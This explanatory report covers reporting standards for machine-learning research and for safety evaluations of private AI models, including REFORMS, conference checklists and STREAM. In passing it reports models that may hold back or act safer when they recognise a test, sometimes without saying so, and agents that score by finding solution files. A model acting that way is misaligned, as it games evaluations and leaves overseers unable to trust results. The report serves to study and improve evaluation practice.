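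Three items on metrics and uncertainty require authors to justify their main measure of performance, show how uncertain the results are, and justify any statistical tests. A poorly chosen measure can make a useless model look good. If 5% of patients have a disease, a model that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate but misses every case.

The last two items concern generalisability. Authors must give evidence that their findings hold beyond the sample and name the settings where they don't expect the findings to hold. For example, a model that detects pneumonia in images from one hospital may fail on images from another because the hospitals produce them slightly differently.

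About a third of the REFORMS items require a reason as well as a fact, whereas CONSORT mostly covers what investigators did. The reasons help readers better judge a study's quality, but authors can still complete every item with weak arguments.

### How the authors agreed the list, and what it leaves out

The 19 authors, who work in computer science, mathematics, social science and health research, agreed on the list among themselves. Most had organised or spoken at a workshop on reproducibility, according to Princeton University's *REFORMS* page. The group started from three existing checklists, met online, dropped items that would apply to few studies and flagged unclear wording. They report no outside survey like the one for CONSORT 2025, so the list reflects the views of a much narrower group. The EQUATOR Network nevertheless includes it in its database of guidelines.

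REFORMS does not cover traditional statistical modelling, simulations, commercial predictions such as who will click on an advertisement, or research that aims to improve machine-learning methods. It is less useful when researchers can check a result directly, for instance by testing a new drug in a laboratory. Authors and referees decide which items apply to a given study.

No study appears to have measured whether REFORMS makes papers more complete or leakage less common. Kapoor and colleagues cite an early review of CONSORT and the comparison of Nature with Cell as evidence that checklists work, but both are observational. Reporting could improve a lot. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a review of 216 studies on summarising medical texts found that 211 mentioned no reporting standard. In *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis*, an audit against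 a similar checklist, 98% of studies reported some measure of performance, but 98% gave no details of how they calculated the sample size they needed.

### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where reviewers assess whole papers, as journal reviewers do. In 2019, NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to complete a reproducibility checklist. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) describe the results in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*.

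About 40% of authors reported supplying code with their submission, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. Reviewers may have overlooked some of the code, but the gap is a reason to check authors' answers. Only 34% of reviewers said the answers had helped them evaluate a paper.

The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code in the final version rose from less than 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. But NeurIPS also introduced a policy in 2019 that it expected code with most accepted papers on new algorithms. At ICML, another large conference with a similar policy, the share reached 67% in 2019, a year before ICML adapted the NeurIPS checklist. The policy, or a general trend, could therefore explain much of the rise. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved papers.

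Conferences on natural language processing (AI for text and speech) introduced a similar checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed the answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences. For eight of ten items, the share of submissions whose authors said they had reported the information was higher than the share found in a manual check of 50 earlier papers. Authors may overstate what they report, so this comparison could exaggerate the checklist's effect. The rates also barely changed from one conference to the next, so any improvement seems to have stalled.

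Submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors answered "yes" throughout without checking their papers. To make authors more accountable, they recommend that conferences publish the answers.

EMNLP, one of the largest of these conferences, did so in 2025 for a newer checklist that also covers ethics and risks. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the answers for 3,214 papers. In the main part of the conference, 281 of 1,809 checklists (15.5%) contained a contradiction, although the paper's abstract gives 6%. For example, some authors answered that they had used no datasets, code or models, but also that they had documented them. More than half of all authors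 had not discussed the potential risks of their work.

Authors who answered "no" to an item that applied to them had to explain why. About 10% of these explanations were blank, and another 35% had ten words or fewer. Jinnath and Zhao count both groups as inadequate, but length is a crude test, since one of their own example explanations, "The artifacts are used with their original license," has only eight words. The blanks and contradictions are better evidence of carelessness. The conference could prevent most of them with a form that rejects empty boxes and disables questions that don't apply.

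Better forms would not ensure that the answers are true. Under the NeurIPS instructions, reproduced in *Lost in the Request* (2026), a paper without a checklist will be rejected, but answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. This encourages honest answers, but it means that NeurIPS enforces completion of the form and leaves reviewers to judge any gaps. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) adds that someone who fabricated results could fill out REFORMS just as easily as the NeurIPS checklist. In a Princeton University article, Arvind Narayanan, a REFORMS co-author, described a more modest aim, "to keep honest people honest".

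### A language model that checks the answers

In 2024, NeurIPS authors could try a checklist assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 before submitting their papers. For each of the 15 checklist questions, the model received the paper and the author's answer and explanation, and returned comments and a score. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports on 234 submissions to the assistant.

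Of the 63 authors who completed surveys both before and after using the assistant, about 70% found it useful and a similar share planned to make changes. All were volunteers, and there was no comparison group. The assistant seems to have raised too many concerns, since it recommended improvements on at least eight of the 15 questions for every submission. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccurate feedback, often because the model had missed something already in the paper.

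Many of the changes improved the checklist more than the paper. Of the 35 responses that described planned changes, 14 mentioned explaining checklist answers better, while only six mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing. When authors submitted a paper twice and changed an explanation, more than half of the new explanations were at least twice as long as the originals.

Goldberg and colleagues also found that an author could make the assistant considerably more lenient by having an AI model rewrite the explanations, even with fabricated content. Dishonest authors can exploit any checker that relies on their account of the paper, so it would be safer for the checker to look for each item in the paper itself.

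### Extensions for medical AI

Medical researchers have adapted their own guidelines for AI. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension for trials of AI systems, requires authors to state which version of the algorithm they used. CONSORT had no such item, and without that information a hospital cannot tell whether the product it is buying is the one investigators tested.

TRIPOD is a 2015 guideline for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or the course of a disease. Its 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI, covers machine learning as well as older statistical methods and has a new item on how researchers involved patients and the public. TRIPOD-LLM adapts the guideline to language models. It has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, according to the overview in *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), and covers studies in which researchers develop, fine-tune, prompt or evaluate a model. Authors must explain how they designed and chose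 their prompts.

### From open research to private models

Much of REFORMS applies to a safety test on a private model. A developer can state what its claim covers, how it chose the test questions, which baseline it used, how uncertain the score is and where the result might not hold. Leakage also matters, because the model's training data may have included test questions. This would make the model look more dangerous than it is in a test of dangerous knowledge, but could make it look safer in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

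REFORMS protects less against scores that are too low. Most of the relevant items guard against exaggerated performance, since scientists usually benefit from a high score. But a developer that wants to show its model can't help someone build a weapon benefits from a low score, and no item deals directly with elicitation.

The checklist also assumes that researchers can usually share their code and data. When data are too sensitive to publish, Kapoor and colleagues suggest releasing an artificial dataset that imitates them. Pineau and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment on a public dataset, and Magnusson and colleagues recommend that conferences let authors submit confidential code privately. These solutions only partly work for a private model. A score on public questions does not confirm a score on secret ones, and a developer that publishes its own model report has no conference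 reviewers to send its code to. Outsiders with paid access may not be able to repeat the test either, because companies can change their models without adequate notice.

Access matters most for verifying the leakage items. Before REFORMS, Kapoor and Narayanan designed a separate questionnaire on leakage. According to Princeton University's page about it, others can verify the answers only if they can reproduce the analysis. For a private model, they would also have to search the training data for the test questions. Readers outside the company cannot do this, so they cannot check a developer's statement that the two do not overlap.

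## What must a safety result on a private model state to be interpretable?

Readers can interpret a safety result if they know what danger the test concerns and how misleading the score could be. For most tests, they need eleven kinds of fact. A developer can usually state each in a sentence or two, but omitting even one can make a worrying result look reassuring.

Suppose a company publishes this sentence about a private model: "The model scored 42% on our hazardous-biology test, below our 50% threshold." Most readers would find it reassuring. Each example below adds a fact to the sentence, and several of these facts reverse its meaning.

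### The claim and the threshold

A test on solving biology laboratory problems may show whether a model could help a beginner who would otherwise get stuck, but it is poor evidence about whether the model could help an experienced virologist design something new. So the report should state who the imagined attacker is and what help the model might give. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues require both, along with the type of weapon. Their sample text describes a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree.

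A safety result must include the reason for its threshold, because the meaning of a score depends on how well people do on the same questions. Suppose a model scores 42%. If science graduates with no training in virology get half the questions right, the model does worse than a beginner and probably can't give expert help. But if leading virologists get only half right, it is close to expert level.

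A score on one side of a threshold can also be stronger evidence than a score on the other. In another of STREAM's sample texts, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a higher score is only a reason to test further, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than real laboratory work. "Below our threshold" could therefore mean either that the company has ruled out the danger or that it has not yet found it.

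Readers also need to know when the company set the threshold. If it chose 50% after seeing the score of 42%, the model could hardly have failed. A dated record made before the test would show that the company set the threshold without knowing the score.

### The questions and the grading

A score of 42% could mean 21 right answers out of 50 or 210 out of 500. With 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 56%, which includes the threshold. A model that would get half of all such questions right would score 42% or less about one time in six, just because of which questions the company happened to choose. With 500 questions, the interval is about 38% to 46%, and such a model would score that low less than one time in 1,000.

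Some tests are even smaller. OpenAI describes one, quoted in Turner (2026), *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, that uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. If a test had 21 right-or-wrong questions and a model scored about 50%, the confidence interval would run from about 30% to 70%. OpenAI calls its test exploratory. Using unpublished results helps because the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

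These intervals treat the questions as a sample from a larger set. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions. If a model gives the same 21 right answers every time, its accuracy on the company's 50 questions is exactly 42%, but its accuracy on similar questions could still be anywhere between about 28% and 56%. An attacker won't keep to the company's questions, so the range is usually the relevant figure for safety.

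The format of the questions also affects what a score means. If each question has four possible answers, random guessing will score about 25%, so a model that scores 42% may be able to answer only about 23% of the questions without guessing. Guessing rarely works on questions that need short written answers, so the same score on those reflects far more knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues note that for its report on the o3 model, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. Readers who compared the result with published multiple-choice scores could have underestimated the model. An example question helps readers judge the difficulty, even with the dangerous parts blacked out, but the developer must say whether it is typical.

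Developers often use another language model to grade written answers. If the grader rejects a quarter of the right answers and accepts 5% of the wrong ones, a model that got about 53% right would score 42%. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a strict grader makes the model look safer than it is, and a lenient one makes it look more dangerous.

Where the questions have clear right answers, developers should report how often the grader accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones, because overall accuracy does not show which error is more common. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, judged plans for a block-stacking puzzle. It rejected only one of 55 valid plans but accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones.

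For less clear-cut questions, readers need to know how often the grader agrees with experts and how often the experts agree with each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automated grader scored the same 168 images. Agreement between pairs of people averaged 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The grader's agreement with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, which would look poor without the human figure for comparison. Replacing the grader with a fifth person would not have made the scores more reliable.

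### The model behind the score

Companies test several versions of a model before release. If a score of 42% came from a version saved six weeks before the end of training, the released model may score higher. Under STREAM, developers must state which versions they tested and whether any was identical to the released one. If none was, developers must also estimate how much the tested and released versions differ in ability in order to earn full credit.

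The same underlying model can behave very differently with different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of an OpenAI model, including an early one with its biological filters switched off. In a test about evading screening, the variants with full production safeguards refused throughout, but the early variant rarely refused to help. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A report that gave a refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" without naming the variant could therefore have been accurate but misleading.

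Refusals also affect tests of knowledge. Suppose safeguards made the model refuse ten of the 50 hazardous-biology questions, and the company counted those as wrong. The model would then have answered 40 questions and got 21 right, or 52.5%, which is above the threshold. That figure could also mislead, because the refused questions may have been harder or easier than the rest. The model's score without safeguards could be anywhere from 42%, if it could have answered none of the ten correctly, to 62%, if it could have answered them all.

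The company could narrow that range by repeating the test without safeguards, but that score may also be an imperfect measure of the model's ability. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model card in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that removed the safeguards also damaged the model's performance. Developers should report both scores when they have them.

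Elicitation can move a score by just as much. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47% under standard conditions and 53% with extra supporting software. It reaches 64% when it also gets more computing time and is scored on the best of five answers to each question. A report should explain how the testers chose the best answer, because if they used the answer key, an attacker who couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one would not get the same benefit.

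Testers often try out prompts before the final run. If they use the same questions for both, the final score may be too high because they chose prompts that suit those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends separate questions for the two stages and suggests, as a starting point, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. That would leave at most 15 of the company's 50 questions for the final run, where a score of six would have an interval of roughly 20% to 64%. With a small test, a company may have to choose between a biased score and a very imprecise one. For dangerous knowledge, a score that is slightly too high is the safer error, provided the report discloses it.

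### Repeated attempts

An attacker can ask the same question many times. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65%. A company that tested each question once would record a success rate of about 10%.

An average score can conceal how consistently a model answers each question, even when the company runs the test many times. Suppose two models both average 42% on a 50-question test. The first always answers the same 21 questions correctly and fails the rest, while the second has a 42% chance of answering each question correctly. After ten attempts at each question, the first model will still have solved 42% of them, while the second will have solved nearly all of them at least once. If the company counted only questions that a model got right all ten times, the first would score 42% and the second almost zero.

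*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses "reliability gap" for a similar difference, between the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording and the share it answers correctly in every wording. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and tested 18 models on them. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to succeed on repeated runs and on all the variants in a group.

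Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the figures don't describe easy questions in general. The test also didn't cover dangerous abilities. But the gap is large enough to change the conclusion of a safety test.

The best way to score repeated attempts depends on the claim. For dangerous knowledge, one correct answer may be enough if the attacker can recognise it. Consistency matters more for refusals. A model that refuses a harmful request 97% of the time would comply at least once in ten independent attempts about 26% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may fail for the same reason each time, so developers should measure repeated attempts rather than calculate the result from the single-attempt rate. The report should give the number of attempts, the average, and either the share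 of questions with at least one success (for dangerous knowledge) or the share with no failures (for refusals).

### Comparison with people

The same score can look harmless or alarming depending on the baseline, so readers need to know how the company obtained that baseline. Suppose the company reports that "experts scored 50%". If it tested five experts whose scores typically differed from their average by about 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for that average would run from about 31% to 69%. Readers could not tell whether a model scoring within that range was better or worse than the average expert.

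STREAM requires developers to report how many people took the test, their qualifications and how the company recruited them. Developers must also give the time limit, the tools allowed and the incentives to do well. People who rush through a test for a flat fee will probably score lower than they could, which makes the model look more dangerous by comparison. The model will look safer if experts answer only questions in their own speciality, because they will score higher.

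"Human performance" can refer to very different groups, even in tests of similar skills. *VISTA* (2026) compares AI systems with people on three sets of computer games. For the first set, the original study tested 486 members of the public, but its baseline for each level includes only first-time players who completed that level. The baseline for the second comes from two computer science graduate students, one new to the games and one practised. For the third, researchers recruited 106 people online and gave them two minutes per game.

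Some tests have no suitable human baseline, for instance because export rules make it hard to recruit participants. STREAM lets developers explain the gap and offer another comparison, such as a more capable model or the judgement of an expert panel. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparisons with other models can hide a growing danger. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, every report can describe a small change even as the tested ability becomes dangerous.

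### Signs that the model recognised the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. Suppose that in 12 of the 50 hazardous-biology questions, the model wrote in its reasoning that this looked like a safety test. It answered 2 of those 12 correctly (17%) and 19 of the other 38 (50%). One explanation is that the model held back when it noticed the test. Another is that the most obviously dangerous questions were also the hardest. Reporting the counts doesn't show which explanation is right, but it lets readers see that there is a question to investigate.

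The evidence is mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that saying they were being tested had only a limited effect on models' behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests in a safety test. In another experiment, researchers trained models on invented documents about how safety tests work. The models then behaved more safely in such tests without mentioning that they had recognised one.

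The last result limits what a developer can report. The International Network recommends that testers disclose any statements by the model that it is being tested and discuss how they might affect the result. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. Reporting that no such statements were found in 500 transcripts is therefore useful, but it doesn't show that the model behaved as it would in ordinary use.

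### Limits and conflicts of interest

The company should state where its result might not apply. If it tested the model only in English and without photographs, the result gives little information about how the model responds to someone who works in another language or uploads pictures of a failed experiment.

Readers should also know who designed, ran and graded the test, and what those people stood to gain. An outside firm may seem independent but rely on the company for access to its next model. That affects how much readers should trust the firm's judgment calls, such as whether to count a vague answer as correct, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

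With all eleven kinds of fact, the company's sentence might become:

"We tested whether the model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree solve problems in growing a known virus. The test had 50 short-answer questions of typical difficulty for this work. An example is below. We used the released model with its safeguards removed, gave it web search and ran each question ten times. It averaged 42% (95% interval 31% to 53%) and answered 64% of the questions correctly at least once. Twelve virologists, with four hours and internet access, averaged 58%. Before testing, we chose an average of 50% as the level at which we would add safeguards. In a sample that two experts checked, the automated grader rejected 4% of right answers and accepted 3% of wrong ones. In four of 500 transcripts, the model mentioned being tested. We did not test it with photographs. Our own staff wrote and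 ran the test."

This version takes about 150 words, and it weakens the company's conclusion. The interval includes the threshold, and a user with ten attempts could get correct answers to more questions than the average virologist, if the user could recognise which answers were correct. The company might still have good reasons to consider the model safe, but readers can now see that it needs to state those reasons.

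### The minimum beside two published lists

McCaslin and colleagues published the first version of STREAM in August 2025. It has 28 criteria in six groups: threat relevance (three criteria), test construction and grading (nine), elicitation (three), model performance (three), baselines (five) and interpretation of results (five). Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline involves 20 of the 28 criteria, and an open-ended test with an automated grader and a human baseline involves 23.

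Three lead authors each drafted a list, building on a colleague's earlier checklist, and then combined the drafts. They revised the result after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also tried a late draft on two model reports so the team could clarify the wording. The process was much smaller than the one for CONSORT 2025, but few people have experience with these tests.

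The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposed a shorter minimum in 2026 in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED). The institute asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. A score of 83 out of 100, for example, has an interval of 74% to 89%.

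| What the report should state | STREAM | Canadian minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and the threat | Yes | Yes |
| The threshold and when the developer set it | Yes | No |
| The number and kind of questions, with an example | Yes | Partly |
| How the testers scored answers and checked the grader | Yes | Yes |
| The exact model version and how it relates to the released one | Yes | Version only |
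| Active safeguards and refusals | Yes | Only as part of the settings |
| Elicitation | Yes | Partly |
| Number of runs and uncertainty | Yes | Uncertainty only |
| A baseline | Yes | Only other models' scores |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | No | No |
| Limits and conflicts of interest | Limits and some affiliations | Yes |

Both lists include the purpose of the test, the scoring, the model version, the uncertainty and the limits. The Canadian list is meant for every kind of evaluation, which may explain why it has no item on thresholds or human baselines. A company could follow it and still publish a score of 42% with nothing to compare it to except other models.

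STREAM covers far more, but it lacks two of the eleven items. It has no criterion on whether the model recognised that it was being tested. It also doesn't require a general statement of conflicts of interest, although developers must give the affiliations of the people who designed and graded the test. Both gaps would be easy to fill, because the International Network's guidance already covers recognition and CONSORT has had an item on authors' conflicts of interest since 2025.

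STREAM also has criteria that the minimum leaves out, mainly about what the company did with the result. Developers must state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, whether its members disagreed, and how performance might improve in the next few months. In one of STREAM's sample texts, the developer expects users to find ways to improve performance by a factor of about 1.3 within four months, which would raise a score of 42% to about 55%. An increase like that could push a score just below a threshold over it, so a developer that relies on a narrow margin should report such a forecast too.

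STREAM's grading system is less satisfactory. A developer gets half a point for meeting the minimum part of a criterion and a full point for also meeting all or most of the rest. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full marks on every criterion. But the minimum leaves out some of the most important facts. A developer can earn half a point on the threshold criterion by stating that a test could provide strong evidence, without giving the threshold, and half a point on the safeguards criterion without disclosing how many questions the model refused.

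A report could get full marks without mentioning refusals. Developers must disclose them only where applicable, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will often be unable to tell whether such a condition applies. If a developer doesn't mention that the model refused ten questions, a reader may assume that it refused none. It would be better to require the number every time, even when it is zero.

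### Interpretation and replication

To repeat the company's test exactly, another team would need the model, all 50 questions, the full prompts, the code and every setting. Readers can interpret the result with much less information. They need to know how many questions there were, how hard they were, and that the model had web search and ten attempts. They don't need the questions themselves, and the exact wording of the prompt seldom changes the conclusion.

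Separating the details needed to interpret a result from those needed to replicate it is especially useful for private models, since outsiders often can't repeat the tests anyway. It also reduces the conflict between openness and security, because the details needed for replication are often the ones that could help an attacker or end up in future models' training data. All eleven items are needed for interpretation. Code versions, full prompts and complete records of the model's answers can stay on file for people with permission to check them.

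Some facts serve both purposes, most clearly the exact model version, which readers need to judge whether the score applies to the product they use. The grader's instructions are a borderline case. A summary of them is enough if the developer reports the grader's error rates. Otherwise, readers may need the full instructions to guess how strict the grader was.

### The burden on developers

A company that reports ten open-ended tests under STREAM, each with an automated grader and a human baseline, may need to supply up to 185 answers. McCaslin and colleagues aimed to add little work beyond what a rigorous test already requires. They provide a three-page template that lets developers state a fact once when it applies to several tests, and they found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria.

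This is a good answer for facts that the testers already have, such as the number of questions or the model version, but it is less convincing for facts that require extra research. In the sample text on human baselines, 15 experts work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, at a cost of up to $24,000 before bonuses. STREAM lets a company avoid this expense by explaining why it has no human baseline. That keeps the burden low, but a company can then follow the standard without obtaining the comparison that readers need most.

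Testers may be shorter of time than of money. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and an updated version on November 6. It delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. On such a schedule, testers can easily record facts as they work but will struggle to reconstruct them afterwards. Developers would save them work by providing the checklist before testing begins.

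### The risk of box-ticking

A second goal of STREAM was to make superficial compliance difficult. McCaslin and colleagues asked questions that a company can't answer with a general assurance, such as what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone had independently reviewed the answers. They avoided vaguer questions, like whether the report describes how the developer made the test.

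Specific questions don't guarantee useful answers. A developer can earn full credit on STREAM's item about checking an automated grader by briefly explaining why it did no checks. This is reasonable for a disclosure standard, because readers learn that nobody checked the grader. But a total score wouldn't distinguish that report from one whose developer tested the grader carefully. As with CONSORT at BMJ Open, STREAM's main value could be that it gives outside readers something definite to ask for. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses it this way.

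ISED's post also warns that an overly rigid format may discourage new methods or encourage evaluators to game it. A short list of required facts allows more variation, good and bad, than a detailed form. The best compromise is probably to specify which facts evaluators must report and let them choose the wording.

### Agents and human trials

STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks so far, but McCaslin and colleagues believe it would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, such as cybersecurity. Other kinds of test are a bigger problem. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft of voluntary practices, also covers only benchmarks, and the International Network's guidance excludes agent tests and human trials.

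An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps to complete a task. STREAM already lists some relevant details to report, including the agent's tools, its supporting software and the definition of success. But agents can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Suppose an agent completes 21 of 50 tasks, but in six of them it found a file containing the solution. Counting those six as failures, it scored 15 out of 50, or 30%. If instead the software crashed during five of the agent's failed tasks, the agent completed 21 of the 45 tasks that ran properly, or 47%.

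Testers usually discover such problems by reading the record of the agent's actions. NIST recommends reviewing these records for cheating, with help from AI tools when there are too many for people to read. A report on an agent test should state who reviewed the records, how many they covered, and how the testers counted the affected tasks. It should also explain how the test environment differs from the real one. Turner quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. Success in the simulation does not show that the model could run a real laboratory, where equipment breaks and samples spoil.

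Agents may also be inconsistent from one run to the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points this out and presents its researchers' work on agent reliability. The item on repeated runs is therefore at least as important for agents as for question-and-answer tests, although long tasks make repeated runs more expensive.

Reports of human trials need further disclosures. An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with and without help from an AI model. It measures the danger people worry about much more directly than a quiz does, but it has most of the problems of a medical trial. Readers need to know how the researchers assigned participants to the two groups and how many dropped out, as CONSORT requires.

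Readers also need to know whether participants kept to their assigned group. People in a drug trial usually can't get the new drug elsewhere, but people in an uplift study can open a chatbot at home. Suppose 20% of people complete a task without AI and 40% complete it with AI. If a quarter of the group without AI secretly uses it, 25% of that group will succeed, and the measured benefit will be 15 percentage points instead of 20.

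McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run such studies and added preliminary advice to STREAM. They recommend that researchers report how they defined a "novice", what training participants had in using AI, whether safeguards were active, and what they did to prevent cheating. Several interviewees said that participants often used the AI less than expected, for example because they didn't know they could upload photographs of their experiments. A small benefit could reflect participants' unfamiliarity with the AI, much as a low benchmark score can reflect weak elicitation.

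These differences are a reason to add items for each kind of test, as CONSORT's extensions do for unusual trial designs. With small changes, the eleven items would still apply to an uplift study. The number of participants would matter as well as the number of tasks, and the group without AI would be the baseline.

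## Can results from different developers be compared?

Results from different developers usually can't be compared. Even when readers can interpret each result on its own, the scores may come from different questions, scoring rules or safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported scores on versions of one virology test, but the scores weren't comparable. Published scores for ordinary abilities such as mathematics and coding have the same problem on a much larger scale.

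### What a comparison needs

Suppose one company reports that its model scored 42% on 50 short-answer questions about growing viruses, averaged over ten attempts with web search. Another reports 55% on 200 multiple-choice questions about the same subject, with one attempt and no tools. Both companies supply all eleven kinds of fact that a safety result needs. Readers can compare each model with the experts who took its test, but they can't tell which model knows more, because the first model could look things up and the second model's score includes lucky guesses.

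A direct comparison needs the same questions, answer format, scoring rule, elicitation budget and safeguards. When one of these differs, readers can still compare the results if the developers state the difference and give enough information to estimate its effect. For example, if a company counts refusals as wrong answers and discloses that its model refused 20 of 100 questions, readers can recalculate the score without them. But they can't convert a multiple-choice score into a short-answer score, so someone has to run the test in both formats.

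Using the same questions also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose two models answer 200 questions each, and the first gets 60% right and the second 52%. If they answered different questions of similar difficulty, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −2 to 18 points, so the models might be equally good. If they answered the same questions, the interval would depend on how many questions only one model got right. If the first model got 24 questions right that the second got wrong, and the second got 8 right that the first got wrong, the interval would narrow to about 3 to 13 points. Readers can calculate this narrower interval only if both developers publish their results for each question.

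Elicitation is harder to match, because a prompt may suit one model and not another. In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats scoring answers separately from obtaining them. Evaluators should always score answers with the same criteria and graders, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their aim. To find out what each model can do, they may need a different prompt for each, since a badly suited prompt reveals little about a model's ability.

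Tests of dangerous knowledge usually aim to find the most a model can do, because an attacker will keep looking for a prompt that works. The fairest comparison would therefore give each model the same staff time, number of attempts and computing power, but not necessarily the same prompt.

The software around a model can affect its score as much as the prompt does. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes results from ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but 99% when a new adapter connected it to the games. ARC-AGI-3 tests general ability, but scores on a hacking test that relies on similar software could shift in the same way.

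A developer may use different reasoning settings for different tests of the same model. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs safety tests, such as those on disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning setting because that reflects how most people use the model. It runs capability tests at the highest setting. Both choices are sensible, but readers could not fairly compare OpenAI's refusal rates with those of a rival that tested refusals at the highest setting.

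The safeguards active during a test can change its result completely. When SecureBio asked variants of GPT-6.2 Astra to help evade the checks on orders for synthetic DNA, the variants refused 0%, 2.1% or 100% of requests, depending on which safeguards were active.

A refusal rate also needs to be reported alongside the model's performance on safe prompts, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. The best models on that test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts, but readers can't rank them without also knowing how many safe prompts they refuse.

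### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. It is one of the few tests of dangerous knowledge that several developers use. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes a statement in an Anthropic system card that major labs share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

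In its April 2025 report on o3, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later published a harder format as its recommended one. The model must identify every correct answer and include no wrong ones. When SecureBio tested the same two models this way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti describe the case in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

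A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than its predecessor, although the harder format showed a clear improvement. This matters for safety because a developer may cite a lack of progress since its last model as a reason not to add safeguards.

The harder format can magnify a difference between models. Suppose each question has five statements, and a model must judge all five correctly. If errors are independent, a model that judges 81% of statements correctly will get about 35% of the questions right, and a model that judges 85% correctly will get about 44% right. A gap of four points per statement becomes a gap of nine points per question. Random guessing also succeeds less often in the harder format, about 3% of the time, compared with 20% when picking one of five answers.

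Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer version may have reached its ceiling, the point beyond which better models no longer score higher. A ceiling of 59% would be low, though it could occur if many questions were ambiguous. Chance may also have contributed. If the test had 300 questions, the confidence interval around each score would run from about 53% to 65%, so a real difference could have gone undetected. OpenAI's version also used slightly different questions from the final test. The change of format is the most obvious reason for the gap, but these figures can't isolate its effect.

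Comparisons across years are even easier to get wrong. SecureBio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored about 61%. Compared with the 59% in OpenAI's report on o3, that would suggest almost no progress in 19 months, but it is about 17 points higher than SecureBio's own score for o3. The 17-point gain is the better guide to progress, although the newer score leaves out questions that the model refused, and readers would need to know that SecureBio treated o3's refusals the same way.

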